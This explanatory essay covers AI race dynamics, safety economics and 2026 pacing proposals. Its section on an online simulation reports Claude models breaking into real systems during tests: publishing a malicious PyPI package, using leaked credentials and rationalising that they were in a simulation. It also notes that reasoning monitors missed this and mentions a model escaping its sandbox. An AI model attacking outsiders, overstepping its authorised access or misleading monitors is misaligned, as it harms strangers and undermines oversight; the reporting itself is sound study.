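Waymo could spend years preparing because Alphabet funded the work. Leading AI developers argue that they have less freedom, because a company that slows down alone will fall behind rivals that don't. The argument has four premises: caution slows learning, companies that learn more slowly lose customers or investors, much of the harm from carelessness falls on other people, and no rule makes rivals equally careful. If all four hold, every company may prefer a slower industry and still have good reason to go fast.

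### What a careful firm loses and gains

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales and reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The delay would reduce expected harm by $200 million, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would have to pay for only 30% of the damage, its own expected bill would fall by just $60 million, $40 million less than the delay would cost it. Economists call the damage that falls on others an externality.

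Caution is costly if a firm gives up any income for it, as this one does, but it is unprofitable only if the loss exceeds what the firm gains from fewer accidents and greater trust. The firm can be cautious without an agreement unless it can't survive the loss or its owners won't accept it. A firm with large reserves could easily bear a loss of $40 million.

Liability law can make caution profitable by charging the firm for all the damage, which raises its saving from caution to $200 million. However, a firm worth $3 billion can't pay for a $10 billion accident. Bankruptcy limits its loss to 30% of the damage, so its saving falls back to $60 million.

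Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would need a premium of at least $300 million from the fast firm and $100 million from the cautious one, a difference that would more than pay for the delay. But to set those premiums, the insurer has to know that the risks are 3% and 1%. Robotaxi companies need hundreds of millions of miles to measure rare accidents, and an insurer of new AI models has even less evidence. If it charges both firms the same premium, the cautious firm saves nothing on insurance by delaying.

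Customers may also pay for reliability. If greater trust brought in another $50 million, the delay in the example would make a profit of $10 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes this as the company's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls it a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety and careful ones succeed commercially.

Anthropic's results suggest that a company known for stressing safety can at least make money. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. These results don't show that caution caused the success, or that Anthropic was much more cautious than its rivals. Karpf, a critic of self-regulation, also points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concerns had not led him to delay the company's sale of shares.

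Regulation would limit rivals' freedom to be careless, but developers influence the rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a different complaint about OpenAI, which had proposed measures such as auditing and incident reporting while some of its executives backed a lobbying group that favours industry-friendly policies.

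### A race between two firms

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each firm has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest score wins, where

score = c − s.

The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A firm values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

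Suppose firm A has a capability of 1.2 and firm B has 0.8, both know this, and e is 1, so each firm considers losing as bad as a disaster. If A chose full safety, its score would be 0.2, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.6. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.4, which raises its score to 0.8. B could match that only with no safety. A wins, but the chance of disaster is 60%.

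When both firms know the gap between their capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The race is therefore most dangerous when the firms are nearly equal in capability. If e is 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of disaster, and a gap of 1 or more gives no chance of disaster.

The result changes when neither firm knows any capability, even its own. If μ is 2, e is 1, and both firms choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. A firm that cut its safety level to 0.8 would win about 60% of the time, but its chance of a safe win would fall to 48%, so neither firm has a reason to cut. The table shows the average chance of disaster for three combinations of μ and e.

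| What each firm knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 42% |

A smaller μ makes the race more dangerous because firms differ less in skill, so cutting safety is more likely to decide who wins. More competitors also make it more dangerous, and with four firms instead of two, the 0% in the first column rises to 50%.

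Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as firms learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In the table, the race is always at least as safe when firms know no capabilities as when they know one. But if firms know their own capabilities, learning their rival's makes the race more dangerous in the first column and safer in the third. With less enmity, a firm that knows it is well behind would rather let the leader win safely than take a large risk to overtake it.

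The model is very simple. It has a single prize and a single moment of danger, while real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from smaller accidents. It also leaves out liability, regulators and customers who value safety.

### When safety costs less performance

The model assumes that each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. If it lowers performance by λ units instead, the leader's safety level becomes gap/(λe). With a λ of 0.5, firm A from the example could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. With a λ of 0.4 or less, A could be completely safe and still win.

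Some safety work does not slow learning. In the robot experiments, a better-designed safety layer let simulated robots learn faster under the same limits. An AI developer that stops its models from cheating on training tasks may likewise get models that are both safer and more useful. This is the most direct objection to the premise that caution slows learning, but it applies only to measures that improve performance, and waiting six weeks before training a model is not one of them.

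A firm can also be tempted to take on more danger when safety becomes easier to achieve. If a new technique halves the risk of an accident on each task, and the developer responds by giving its agents three times as many equally dangerous tasks, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied a more detailed trade-off in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), in which firms divide their spending between safety and performance. In their model, raising the price of computing makes a race between equal firms safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one firm could make disaster very unlikely, much as a wide lead does in the simpler model.

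### How much depends on trust

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help firms cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. An invented example illustrates these conditions, and its figures are the first firm's payoffs.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
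| Firm is cautious | 8 | 1 |
| Firm is fast | 6 | 3 |

Let q be the probability, in the firm's view, that its rival will be cautious. Caution is the better choice if

8q + 1(1 − q) > 6q + 3(1 − q),

which holds when q is above one half. Trust raises q. Shared upside raises the 8 that the firm gets when both are cautious, and shared downside lowers the 3 that it gets when both are fast. Low exposure means that a firm loses less by being cautious alone, so the 1 is higher. Low advantage means that it gains less by exploiting a cautious rival, so the 6 is lower. If liability reduced the 6 to 4, the firm would need a q of only one third.

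In this example, both firms want to be cautious as long as each expects the other to be, so they could end up racing only because they misjudge each other. Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting beliefs that exaggerate how much rivals' interests conflict. But if a fast firm earned 10 against a cautious rival, speed would be the better choice for every value of q, even if each firm fully trusted the other to be cautious.

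### What developers have written and done

AI developers use safety frameworks to set out what safeguards they will have in place before building or releasing more dangerous models. Some have included exceptions for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

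Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. The company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 stated that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

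These clauses make caution partly conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a single firm, but if several firms follow it, one careless developer can lower standards at all of them. OpenAI's condition keeps it above the lowest standard in the industry but allows it to lower its own standard as that one falls.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless slowed down without a binding agreement. In August 2026, Heath reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*,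 2026).

OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity for existing ones. A firm with more demand than it can serve probably loses fewer sales by delaying its next model, so the pause may have cost OpenAI less than it would have if demand had been weaker.

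Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. It also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

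Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than its voluntary 14. For a developer with four new models a year, the voluntary waits would add up to 56 days and the legal ones to between 240 and 360. The difference is a rough guide to how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to do the same. It is rough because Anthropic regards the 14 days as an experiment, and because a long legal wait might hurt some rivals more than it hurts Anthropic.

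### A simulation that was online

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model was told to find a secret on a fictional target's machine and that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database.

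The people running the tests wrongly assumed that the models were in a closed simulation and couldn't harm outsiders, and they ran the models without the safeguards that protect released versions. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

The models' beliefs are harder to judge. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first thought this explained the attack. Anthropic later concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.

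A careful learner would not need to be certain before stopping. Suppose it puts the chance that it is connected to the real internet at 1 in 1,000, and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if it is connected as if it isn't. The chance rises to about 9%, which is far too high to justify an attack that could harm strangers.

A model's false confidence can also mislead the systems meant to catch its mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

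Correcting the testers' prior would not always have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

In the four Anthropic incidents, some caution would almost certainly have saved time. Checking that a test network is offline is a small job, whereas Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases and agreed to an outside investigation of at least eight weeks by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But a misconfigured test is not evidence that the company was in a hurry.

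### Proposals for agreed limits

By September 2026, some developers were openly asking for a slower race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (22 November 2026) suggested measuring the limit by perplexity, also expressed as pretraining loss. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

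On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that cautious developers need shared rules so that they are not left behind. OpenAI wrote that its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

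That supports the claim that caution is costly. It doesn't show that caution is unprofitable or impossible without an agreement, since OpenAI paused and stayed in business. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. If they mean this unconditionally, OpenAI would have to stop at some point even if no other developer did.

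Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three problems with a limit based on loss. The limit misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Developers could easily make the loss figure look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on the first stage could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks.

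The figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) illustrate the first problem. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

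A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would therefore also track capability after all training is finished, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not reflect advances outside the first stage of training and is hard to compare between developers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that limiting perplexity would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. They also worry that developers could manipulate the figure.

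Pachocki accepted that publishing loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, such knowledge can lead closely matched firms to cut safety. The risk may be small here because each company measures loss on its own data, so rivals can compare the shapes of the curves but can't tell how far apart the companies are.

In his reply, Kaplan leaves room for some caution without an agreement, since Anthropic had already delayed its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the voluntary measures together with principles for legislation. Anthropic's position is thus that a firm can take some precautions alone but would need rules to go much further.

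An agreement to be cautious may also fail without enforcement. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Karpf argues that outside monitoring works in banking because the government can impose serious penalties. In the payoff example, a promise without penalties can only raise q, the firm's confidence that its rival will be cautious. That may be enough if a fast firm earns 6 against a cautious rival, but not if it earns 10. A penalty of 4 for going fast would make caution the better choice in both cases, whatever the rival did.
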